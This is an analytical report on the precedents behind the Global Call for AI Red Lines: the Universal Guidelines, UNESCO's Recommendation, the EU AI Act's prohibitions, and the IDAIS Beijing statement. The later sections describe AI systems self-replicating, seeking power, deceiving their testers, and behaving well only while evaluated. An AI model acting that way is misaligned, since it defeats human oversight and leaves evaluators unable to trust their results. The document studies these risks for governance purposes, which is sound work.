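# The precedents behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines

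## The 2025 call and the oldest proposals it cites

Three research and policy organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal to governments, on 22 September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. Its signatories ask governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. The organisers list earlier laws, declarations and company pledges that they want governments to build on. How much support these precedents provide depends on what each text requires, and of whom.

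### The call and its signatories

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris, organised the Global Call with The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the UN. The campaign's launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), counts more than 200 people and 70 organisations as signatories, including nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates. By mid-2026 the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, counted more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

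The signatories include Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Some signatories work at companies that red lines would constrain, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. They signed as individuals, and the list of organisations that signed includes Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large models, but not their employers.

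The text they signed has four short paragraphs. The first two warn of risks ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and of AI systems that will become increasingly hard to control. The other two ask for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Only one sentence mentions precedents, stating that the red lines should "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments", but it names no framework or company.

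All further detail, including the definition of a red line, the examples and the precedents, is in a list of questions and answers on the website. The organisers note there that the answers may not capture every signatory's views, and they have updated them since the launch to cover events of 2026. Somebody who signed in September 2025 therefore supported the demand for red lines and the general idea of building on what exists. The reading of each precedent is the organisers' own, as is the timetable in the answers, which is milder than the signed text. Under that timetable, success by the end of 2026 could mean a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers that starts them.

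Many of the call's supporters worry about extinction, but the signed text does not contain the word. The organisers left it out because they wanted the broadest coalition they could get and judged that it would have kept most of the former heads of state and many organisations from signing. They wrote instead about the loss of "meaningful human control", which they see as the step before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Early signatories had also told them that policymakers would find this more concrete.

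### What counts as a red line

The organisers define a red line as a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. This differs from most regulation of technology, which allows an activity once somebody has met certain conditions.

A red line on uses forbids people and organisations to do something with AI, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their conduct and treats them accordingly. A red line on behaviours concerns what the AI system itself does or can do, such as copying itself without explicit human authorisation. Both are duties on humans, because only people and organisations can obey a law, but they require different inspections. An inspector looking for social scoring would have to examine the operator's purposes and records, since the same software might be harmless if someone else used it. To detect self-replication,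 somebody has to test the system, preferably before its release. The organisers apply this distinction a little loosely, since they list a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents for cyberattacks under behaviours, although releasing an agent is something people do.

The Global Call does not endorse any specific red line. Its organisers offer their examples as the kind of boundary that could win broad consensus, and leave the choice and wording to talks between scientists and diplomats.

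### The precedents on the list

The organisers cite nine precedents in response to the question of whether governments would be starting from scratch. The table sorts them by whom they address and whether they are binding.

| Precedent | Whom it addresses | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Guidelines for AI (2018) | Institutions that run AI systems; on one point, national governments | None |
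| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | States | None; states apply it voluntarily |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies and public bodies | Binding in the EU |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States | Binding on states that ratify it |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | The two states | None; a political statement |
| IDAIS Beijing statement (2024) | Developers and governments | None |
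| Seoul commitments (2024) | The companies that signed | None; voluntary pledges |
| Companies' safety frameworks | The company that wrote each one | Company policy |
| America's AI Action Plan (2025) | US federal agencies | None; a policy programme |

Two of the nine are binding law, and only one of those, the EU AI Act, has a list of outright bans (Article 5). Most of the lines on what AI systems themselves may do come from the non-binding entries: the five red lines that scientists drew in Beijing, company pledges, and the termination clause of the Universal Guidelines. The American plan is an odd entry because it contains no red line. The organisers describe it as a proposal for a system of evaluations on which somebody could later set thresholds.

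The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that includes most European states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The organisers call it the first binding treaty on the subject, and states that join must keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty is softer on prohibitions, urging countries to consider whether they need moratoriums or bans, according to *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024).

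The statement on nuclear weapons dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use them. It is the only item on the list in which the two leading AI powers agreed on the same specific limit, but it has no treaty or means of verification behind it. The organisers also stretch it somewhat. Their example of a nuclear red line covers "critical command-and-control decisions" as well as launch authority, and they describe all of this as a principle the two countries have already agreed on.

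### The Universal Guidelines for AI

The oldest text on the list, the Guidelines, came out of privacy advocacy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, set up a coalition called The Public Voice in 1996. The coalition unveiled the Guidelines (Think Digital Partners, 2018) in Brussels on 23 October 2018, during the annual conference of the world's data protection commissioners. Marc Rotenberg, a founder of EPIC, helped draft them, according to the Tech Policy Press author page *Marc Rotenberg*, and signed the Global Call seven years later.

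Just before the guidelines' release, EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels* (2018) listed more than 150 experts and 40 organisations as endorsers, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science. By July 2021, the count in EPIC's *AI and Human Rights* had grown to more than 250 experts and 60 organisations in 40 countries. The Global Call's phrase "hundreds of experts and dozens of civil society organizations" is therefore accurate, but the label over it, "Scientific Consensus", is less so. The endorsers in Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) include computer scientists and the Federation of American Scientists, but many of the organisations are privacy and consumer groups. A few are small software firms, and none is a large AI developer. The list seems not to have been vetted very closely,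 since it includes an organisation in Fiji named "Nn3rBi4GwJMRk".

The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contains twelve principles, two of which are flat prohibitions. Most of the others require institutions to meet a standard, such as making accurate decisions, avoiding unfair bias, securing their systems, or letting people know the basis of a decision that concerns them.

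The first prohibition is that no institution may "establish or maintain a secret profiling system". In the explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice derives this from institutions' duty to identify themselves. The operator of an AI system typically knows a great deal about an individual, who may not know that the operator exists, and people cannot challenge a profile they don't know about.

The ban on unitary scoring forbids national governments to keep a "general-purpose score" on their citizens or residents. It is the only principle that singles out national governments. The drafters reasoned that data protection law already disfavours universal identification numbers, because they let an authority join up records from different parts of a person's life, and that a universal score is worse because it also determines in advance how the person will fare in all those parts. They saw some risk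 that companies would introduce such scores too, but competition and regulation might restrain a company, while nothing comparable restrains a government. The final ban, which covers only general-purpose scores, is narrower than the September 2018 draft published by EPIC. That draft would have forbidden national governments to keep any "score on its citizens or residents", which, read literally, includes a tax office's fraud-risk score.

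The twelfth principle, the termination obligation, is the one the Global Call emphasizes most. It requires an institution to shut down any AI system it has set up "if human control of the system is no longer possible". The memorandum explains the principle in two sentences, which add only that the obligation presumes systems must remain within human control.

As an example of a red line on behaviours, the Global Call's organisers propose to prohibit "the development of AI systems that cannot be immediately terminated" if people lose meaningful control of them. They add that they based this on the Universal Guidelines. The two rules have the same purpose and little else in common:

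- The 2018 duty falls on the institution that runs a system. The ban in the Global Call's example falls on whoever develops one.
- The 2018 duty begins when control has gone. The ban applies before the system exists, and a developer could break it even if nothing ever went wrong.
- To comply in 2018 terms, an institution has to act. To comply with the ban, a developer has to show that the system has a certain property, namely that people can switch it off at once even when they no longer control what it does.

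The newer version is arguably the better rule. If the duty to shut a system down begins only once control is impossible, the institution may be unable to carry it out. Requiring a working off switch from the start avoids this problem. The September 2018 wording came closer to a solution because it at least looked ahead, applying the duty if an institution "will lose control". Other parts of the Guidelines also offer some support for requiring the switch from the start. The assessment obligation requires institutions to evaluate a system before they deploy it, and the memorandum adds that a project with substantial risks should not go forward.

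Still, this is a new proposal, though it descends from an older one, and the people who endorsed the Guidelines in 2018 did not endorse it. They also had different systems in mind. The preamble refers to decisions on employment, housing, credit and criminal sentencing, and the drafters limited their concern to systems that affect people's rights. Elsewhere in the same set of answers, the Global Call's organisers do report the original correctly, as an obligation to shut a system down.

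The Guidelines are not binding, but they call for their principles to be incorporated into ethical standards, national laws and international agreements. EPIC urged the US National Science Foundation to adopt them and later proposed them as a basis for federal legislation. Five years after the Guidelines appeared, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which Rotenberg founded, wrote that national laws and international frameworks had adopted many of the principles, but it did not single out the termination obligation. Adoption is easier to show for the scoring principle, since both the EU AI Act and the UNESCO Recommendation include a ban on social scoring.

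### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO is the UN agency for education, science and culture. Its General Conference, in which every member state has a seat, adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) on 23 November 2021. The clause relevant to the Global Call is the last sentence of paragraph 26: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." It comes under a principle of proportionality, after several sentences on how to justify the choice of an AI method. The paragraph does not define either practice.

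The clause is wider than the 2018 ban because it also covers mass surveillance and applies to companies as well as governments. It is weaker because it uses "should not" instead of "no national government shall". Paragraph 36 has a similar clause, which the Global Call's list does not mention: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." The phrase "as a rule" leaves room for exceptions, which a red line, as the organisers use the term, would not.

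The organisers describe the ban on social scoring and mass surveillance as "adopted by all 193 UNESCO member states". That is true, but the General Conference recommended that states apply the text "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures their own constitutions call for. A state that adopted it has no duty to outlaw social scoring, and no court or inspector can enforce paragraph 26 against it. UNESCO's constitution still obliges members to put a recommendation before their competent authorities and to report on what they have done about it, and UNESCO undertook to help interested states assess how ready they are. A government that builds a scoring system after 2021 also contradicts a norm it publicly accepted, and critics can cite that acceptance.

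It was clear from the start that a government could adopt the text without giving up much. Inter Press Service pointed out that the 193 states include some that are known to use AI for this kind of surveillance. Gabriela Ramos, who led the work at UNESCO, told the South China Morning Post, in *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, that such technologies are invasive and infringe on human rights, but she named no country or company. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, was not among the 193 and had no vote on the text, because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and rejoined only in 2023.

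The clause's origin is somewhat disputed. Randolph and Rotenberg trace it to the UN human rights office. They write that in 2019 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged a ban on AI systems that fail to comply with human rights norms, and that this influenced UNESCO.

The successive drafts make that doubtful. A group of experts finished UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) that May, and its passage on proportionality does not mention social scoring. UNESCO consulted 37 UN bodies on 29 July, according to India Education Diary's *UN System wide consultation on Ethics of AI*. The experts' next text, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is dated 7 September, and its paragraph 26 still has no sentence on social scoring. Forty-eight member states and two observers had sent in comments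 by the end of the year, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), and the secretariat worked them in during January and February 2021. UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), dated 25 June, contains the sentence exactly as the General Conference later adopted it.

So the clause entered between September 2020 and June 2021, most likely through governments' comments or the negotiations that followed. An appeal by Bachelet in 2019 could have prompted it, but only after two drafts and a consultation of UN bodies, and the drafts show no sign of its influence. After governments took over, the words "on a voluntary basis" were also added to the operative clause, which in September 2020 had simply recommended that states apply the text. The addition changed little in law, because a UNESCO recommendation would not have bound states anyway, but it suggests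 that governments wanted the document in which they had just condemned mass surveillance to be read as voluntary.

The appeal that Randolph and Rotenberg describe closely resembles one that Bachelet made in September 2021, three months after the UNESCO text was ready. UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021) reported that she wanted a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and a moratorium on other risky systems until safeguards are in place. The UN report behind her appeal, *The right to privacy in the digital age*, calls for a ban on social scoring by governments. A footnote to that passage cites three sources, including paragraph 26 of UNESCO's June draft, so the documented influence on this point runs from UNESCO to the human rights office.

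The office also made its own argument, which may be more useful to the Global Call than the UNESCO clause. Its report says a ban on government scoring follows from the prohibition of discrimination, which already binds most states by treaty. On that view, government scoring would breach existing obligations even without a new AI agreement. The office's general test also seems to have influenced a 2024 UN resolution. Randolph and Rotenberg quote the resolution's call for states to "cease the use" of AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", which is very nearly the office's 2021 recommendation. The Global Call's list of precedents omits this resolution, although the United States supported it. The resolution does not bind states either, and it leaves each government to decide which systems fail the test.

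### Whether an agreement exists in December 2026

In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the Global Call's deadline, there is no international agreement on red lines for AI. The United States and China have come closest to one in conversation. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains it, according to Voice of America (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security,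 which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is a written agreement. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Such a framework need not prohibit anything, and his target date is almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline.

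## The EU AI Act's prohibited practices

The EU AI Act is the only precedent on the Global Call's list that lets an authority fine someone for crossing a red line. As adopted in June 2024, Article 5 of the Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) prohibited eight practices. Two more bans, on "nudification" apps and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

### From ethics guidelines to law

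The EU first tried to draw red lines for AI in ethics guidelines without legal force. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked a group of 52 experts to write them, and one of the experts, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, worked on the red lines. By March 2019 he thought the attempt had failed. Metzinger (2019) wrote in slides for a talk at the European Parliament, "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more".

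After the guidelines came out in April, Metzinger explained in *Ethics washing made in Europe* what they left out. His draft list had included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control. Members from industry wanted the term "red lines" removed entirely. He was not proud of the compromise, but in the extracts reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* he still calls it the best text in the world on the subject.

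Other participants give similar accounts. In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, group member Pachl reports that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association whose members include Google and Microsoft, made sure the term disappeared. The lobbyist did not want to comment. A section on long-term risks, in which Metzinger and others had warned about very intelligent future systems, also disappeared. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Olle Häggström (2019) recalls that none of the passages he worked on with Metzinger survived.

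The digital rights organisation Access Now, which had a seat in the expert group, told the reporters of *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* that it had pushed there for regulation and red lines. In January 2021, European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, and dozens of other organisations sent the Commission an open letter asking it to include red lines in its upcoming proposal.

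The Commission's draft of April 2021 prohibited four practices: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on eight prohibitions in December 2023. They added bans on predicting crimes from a person's profile, scraping faces from the internet, inferring emotions at work and in education, and sorting people by sensitive traits.

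The final Act also widened the first three bans in the 2021 draft. The ban on manipulation now covers deceptive techniques and financial harm, the ban on exploitation protects people in a difficult social or economic situation, and the ban on social scoring applies to companies too. But the harm must now be "significant", which the draft did not require.

The campaign's main defeat was on facial recognition. In June 2023 Parliament voted to ban all live use in public spaces, with no exceptions for the police, and to stop police and border guards from using emotion recognition, but neither ban survived negotiations with governments.

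### The eight original prohibitions

The table summarises Article 5 as adopted in 2024, following the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Seven of the eight bans cover selling a system, putting it into service and using it, while the last covers only use.

| Practice | What makes it illegal | Exceptions in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely | None |
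| Exploiting vulnerabilities | The system exploits age, disability or a social or economic situation to distort behaviour, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely | None |
| Social scoring | A score based on conduct or personal traits leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | None |
| Predicting individual crime | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime |
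| Scraping faces | Untargeted collection from the internet or CCTV creates or expands a facial recognition database | None |
| Inferring emotions | The system does this at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | The system uses individuals' biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data; categorising such data in law enforcement |
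| Live remote biometric identification | The police, or somebody acting for them, use it in a publicly accessible space | Three, each subject to authorisation |

Article 5 forbids certain consequences of a government score, whereas the Universal Guidelines ban such scores altogether. Under Article 5, an authority may keep a score as long as it does not use it to treat people badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. Similarly, the word "solely" in the ban on crime prediction means that software may still be allowed if it also draws on facts about an actual offence.

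The EU's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets each ban. They compare the prohibited form of facial image scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in every face it finds. Searching the internet for one suspect is legal, but a company cannot avoid the ban by collecting the faces of one group after another until it has everyone's. A company may keep a database it built before the ban applied if it no longer expands it this way and complies with data protection law.

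The Commission does not require intent to harm for manipulation to be prohibited. Its example is a wellness chatbot that talks users into exercising without rest or water. If a heart attack is a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken appropriate precautions, the chatbot is illegal even though the provider wanted to make people healthier.

### Live facial recognition by the police

Remote biometric identification means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces, voices or gait with a database. Article 5 forbids the police to do this live in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

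- to search for missing persons, or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find a person suspected of an offence on a list annexed to the Act, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The police may use the system for these purposes only in member states that have passed a law allowing it. Before using it, they must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop immediately and delete everything they have gathered. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the specific person they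 are looking for, and nobody may make a decision with adverse legal effects based on a match alone.

The European Commission's examples show that this rules out many uses. If a kidnapper is moving a child by car, the police may search for the child in real time, within a defined area and period. They may not do the same for a burglar, even with eyewitness descriptions, because burglary is not on the list. They also may not park a camera van outside a football match and check the crowd against a general watchlist.

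The exceptions for live identification remain contentious because finding one person in a crowd requires scanning everyone else. A country that wants to use the exceptions must already have the cameras, software and database, and Article 5 does not forbid selling or installing these systems. The legislators acknowledged in the Act's preamble that live identification can make a large part of the population feel constantly watched, but held that a substantial public interest outweighs this in narrowly defined situations.

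The larger gap may be that the ban covers only live identification. The Commission considers identification no longer live once the person has probably left the place. In one of its examples, a protest organiser fails to notify the city, an offence that carries at most six months in prison, and the police run stored CCTV footage against photographs from social media. Article 5 does not prohibit this search. The Commission doubts that data protection law would allow it, and cites a judgment against Russia in which the European Court of Human Rights found such a search disproportionate. The AI Act also sets conditions for retrospective searches. These were to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to December 2027.

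The ban also does not cover private operators acting on their own behalf. Article 5 does not prohibit a shopping mall from using live facial recognition to look for shoplifters, unless the police have asked it to. Data protection law can still stop the mall, as it stopped a Dutch supermarket.

### An example: emotions in a call centre

Suppose a call centre buys software that listens to calls and rates how angry each speaker sounds, and first uses it on its employees. The ban applies only if four conditions hold.

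1. The company must sell an AI system, put one into service or use one. Here it uses one.
2. The system must infer emotions. Noticing a raised voice is not enough, but concluding that the speaker is angry is. The European Commission adds that the inference must rest on biometric data, which includes the voice.
3. This must happen at work or in education. The Commission reads "workplace" broadly, so that it includes virtual workspaces, contractors and job applicants.
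4. There must be no medical or safety reason. Checking staff for stress or burnout does not count as one.

All four conditions hold, so the use is illegal. The Commission does allow the software to be used for an employee's personal training, an exception Article 5 does not mention, provided that the results never reach the personnel department and do not affect the job. The biometric condition is not in the wording of the ban either. The Commission takes it from the Act's definition of emotion recognition, so the ban does not cover an employer who analyses the mood of employees' written messages.

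If the company applies the same software to its customers, the third condition is not met, because they are not at work for the company or enrolled in a school. The Commission lists this use, which might help staff cope with angry callers, as one that the emotion ban does not cover. The system is still "high-risk", the Act's category for systems that are legal if they meet requirements such as human oversight, but the 2026 amendment postponed those requirements to December 2027. If the company used the readings to push anxious customers into ruinous purchases, the ban on manipulation could apply.

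A call includes the employee's voice as well as the customer's. The Commission discusses a similar problem with systems that monitor football crowds and also pick up the security staff. Operators must take precautions against screening employees, but an incidental reading does not make the system illegal if employees are not its target. A call centre could presumably argue the same, and its employees would find it hard to tell whether a manager ever reviewed their half of the conversation.

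### Enforcement

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules on fines and supervisory authorities took effect only on 2 August 2025. During those six months, people affected by a prohibited practice could still ask a national court for an injunction. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that also check product safety, are now mainly responsible for enforcement. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. The European Data Protection Supervisor has the same role for EU institutions.

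The Commission's AI Office joined in enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the Office has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. It would therefore normally handle the case if a leading developer's chatbot manipulated its users.

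The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more, which is the highest penalty in the Act. Each member state decides whether and how far authorities can fine public bodies. The ban on live facial recognition binds only the police and those who act for them, so in some countries a police force that breaks it may face no fine.

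The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The rulings it cites on facial recognition in schools, shops and stadiums all apply data protection law, so they are of little help in predicting how a court would interpret Article 5.

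### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act and delaying parts of it. The proposal contained no new prohibition, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council and Parliament each added one in March 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images that xAI's chatbot Grok had made of people without their consent, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported. The institutions reached a deal in May and adopted the law on 8 July. The new bans began to apply less than nine months after the Council and Parliament proposed them, whereas the original eight began to apply almost four years after the Commission's draft.

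The first new ban covers AI that generates or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material. A user breaks either ban only by using a system for that purpose. A provider breaks either ban by offering a system meant to produce such material. A provider also does so by offering a general image generator without built-in "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes.

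Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through Parliament, called this "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. That is fair for apps made for the purpose, but the rule is softer for general image generators. Their providers comply if they have state-of-the-art safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, even if some images get through. The legislators also state in the preamble that they do not want to stop anyone from developing the technical capability.

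The amendment is useful evidence for the Global Call because a legislature added to a list of red lines within months of a scandal, in a law meant mainly to reduce burdens on companies. But the legislature acted only after there were visible victims, and few people would defend that kind of harm. A red line against loss of control would have to come before the first serious case, so the speed of this amendment is a poor guide to how fast governments would agree on one.

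### Objections to the bans

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose of the use, so it also covers a private contractor who runs live facial recognition for an intelligence agency. One argument for the exemption is that national security remains the member states' responsibility under EU law. However, the Act always covers police work, as well as any system that its provider sells for both security and civilian purposes. The European Commission also cites case law under which a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Still, some of the most dangerous uses of AI are military, and Article 5 offers no precedent for banning any of them.

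A second complaint is that the bans on manipulation and exploitation depend on "significant harm", a term the Act does not define. The Commission lists factors to weigh in each case, such as severity, scale, duration and the vulnerability of the people affected. A bruise is usually too little and a serious injury is enough, but most psychological and financial harm falls in between. The Commission responds that consumer law already uses similar standards and that an authority can act as soon as harm is reasonably likely. This makes the rule workable, but less like a red line in the Global Call's sense, because the same technique is legal or illegal depending on how much harm it is likely to do.

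Businesses object to the cost of the Act, and in 2026 the European Parliament and Council accepted that the burden was heavier than expected. They attributed this to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations for the rules on high-risk systems, and postponed those rules. They left all eight original bans unchanged. A short list of prohibitions costs most companies little, because a company that does none of the listed things has hardly anything to document.

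### How far the precedent reaches

The Act shows that 27 countries could agree on binding prohibitions for AI, with authorities to enforce them and large fines for companies that break them. It also covers foreign providers who sell their systems in the EU and foreign operators whose systems produce output used there. But it doesn't stop a company that stays out of the European market from engaging in the prohibited practices elsewhere.

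Article 5 consists mostly of red lines on uses. The bans on manipulation and nudification come close to red lines on behaviours, because a provider can break them through what its system does, whatever the provider intended. The nudification ban could be a model for drafters, because an inspector can test compliance by trying to get the forbidden images out of the system.

None of the bans concerns loss of control, although Metzinger had wanted one that did. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models treat it as a risk for developers to manage. The closest case under the bans is an example in the European Commission's guidelines of a system that recognises when somebody is evaluating it, behaves well until the evaluation ends and then resumes the unwanted behaviour. The Commission calls this particularly dangerous because it defeats human oversight. But it discusses the example under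 the ban on manipulation, so the system would be illegal only if it also distorted people's decisions and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Adding a ban on loss of control to Article 5 would not be enough, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. A system could copy itself without permission in the developer's laboratory, before Article 5 applies to it. The exemption makes sense for social scoring, which harms nobody until an authority uses the score.

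## The Beijing statement and academic work on what AI systems must never do

Twenty-four scientists and governance experts signed a statement in Beijing in March 2024. It covers the loss-of-control risks missing from the EU's bans, and its five red lines apply to AI systems in development as well as those in use. But the signatories could not impose the lines on anyone, and some of the lines are hard to test.

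### The meeting in Beijing

Professors Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 to bring Chinese and Western scientists together. The second took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. According to the announcement *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the hosts were the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, and the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI.

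Besides Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, the signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and British government officials. Several signatories worked at Chinese companies, including Zhang Peng, head of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, called Zhang's and Li's signatures notable because the two had not expressed major concerns about such risks before. It added that the statement was not binding, so neither company had committed to any concrete safety measure. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later signed the Global Call as an organisation.

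On the second day the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but do not name the officials or mention any promise. The statement's Chinese title leaves out "red lines" and translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus".

### The wording of the five lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes each of its five red lines in a sentence or two. All five concern what an AI system does or can do, so they are red lines on behaviours in the Global Call's terms, but they forbid different kinds of things.

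| Red line | What no AI system should do | What the line forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "be able to copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and assistance | A capability |
| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Actions |
| Assisting weapon development | make people much more capable of designing weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons | Mainly an effect on what people can do |
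| Cyberattacks | "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | A capability |
| Deception | "be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | A capability to hide violations of the other four |

Capabilities are the easiest of these to test. The tester gives the system good tools, tells it to do the forbidden thing and sees whether it succeeds. One success shows that the system has the capability, whether or not it would ever use it unprompted. A failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because someone with better tools may succeed.

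Power seeking requires a different test because a system that could gain power still complies with the red line if it never tries to. The tester has to find out whether the system seeks power when nobody has asked it to. No set of tests can include every situation the system will meet after release, and the system may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested.

Whether a system crosses the red line on weapons depends on who is using it. Testing this requires comparing what people can do with and without the system, and the result will differ between a trained chemist and a beginner.

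The deception line covers only deception about whether a system could or would cross the other lines. It protects the tests for those lines. If a system can consistently mislead its testers about its hacking ability, a reassuring result on the hacking test is worthless. A sufficiently deceptive system would also pass the test for deception, so testers would need some evidence that does not come from the system's behaviour, such as an analysis of its internal workings.

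The replication line also covers the creation of new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so an AI system that could develop its own successor without human help would cross it, even if it never copied itself.

### The plan for enforcement

The signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, but they did not specify those levels. Registration would let governments see which advanced systems exist within their borders and give them ways to stop the distribution of dangerous ones.

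National regulators would then adopt globally aligned rules, and a country's rules would have to pass an international audit for it to have access to global markets. A careful developer could therefore lose foreign customers because its government's rules were lax. This would put pressure on governments to join, but the signatories did not say who would conduct the audits or who would exclude a large economy that failed one.

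The most demanding part of the plan would require developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy blog in support of the Global Call, doubts that developers of large language models could do this ("probably they cannot"). Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough, and users keep finding prompts that get around their safeguards. The article concludes that developers should then build different systems, just as the operator of a nuclear plant has to prove it safe before switching it on. How strict the plan would be depends on what regulators accept as convincing. A regulator who took the article's view would have to refuse approval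 to today's leading models, while one who accepted ordinary test results would approve most of them.

Finally, the signatories asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Some signatories proposed less. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, advocated at least 10 or 15% later the same month, and according to AI Safety in China, Zhang Ya-Qin also proposed less than a third.

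### How to draw an enforceable line

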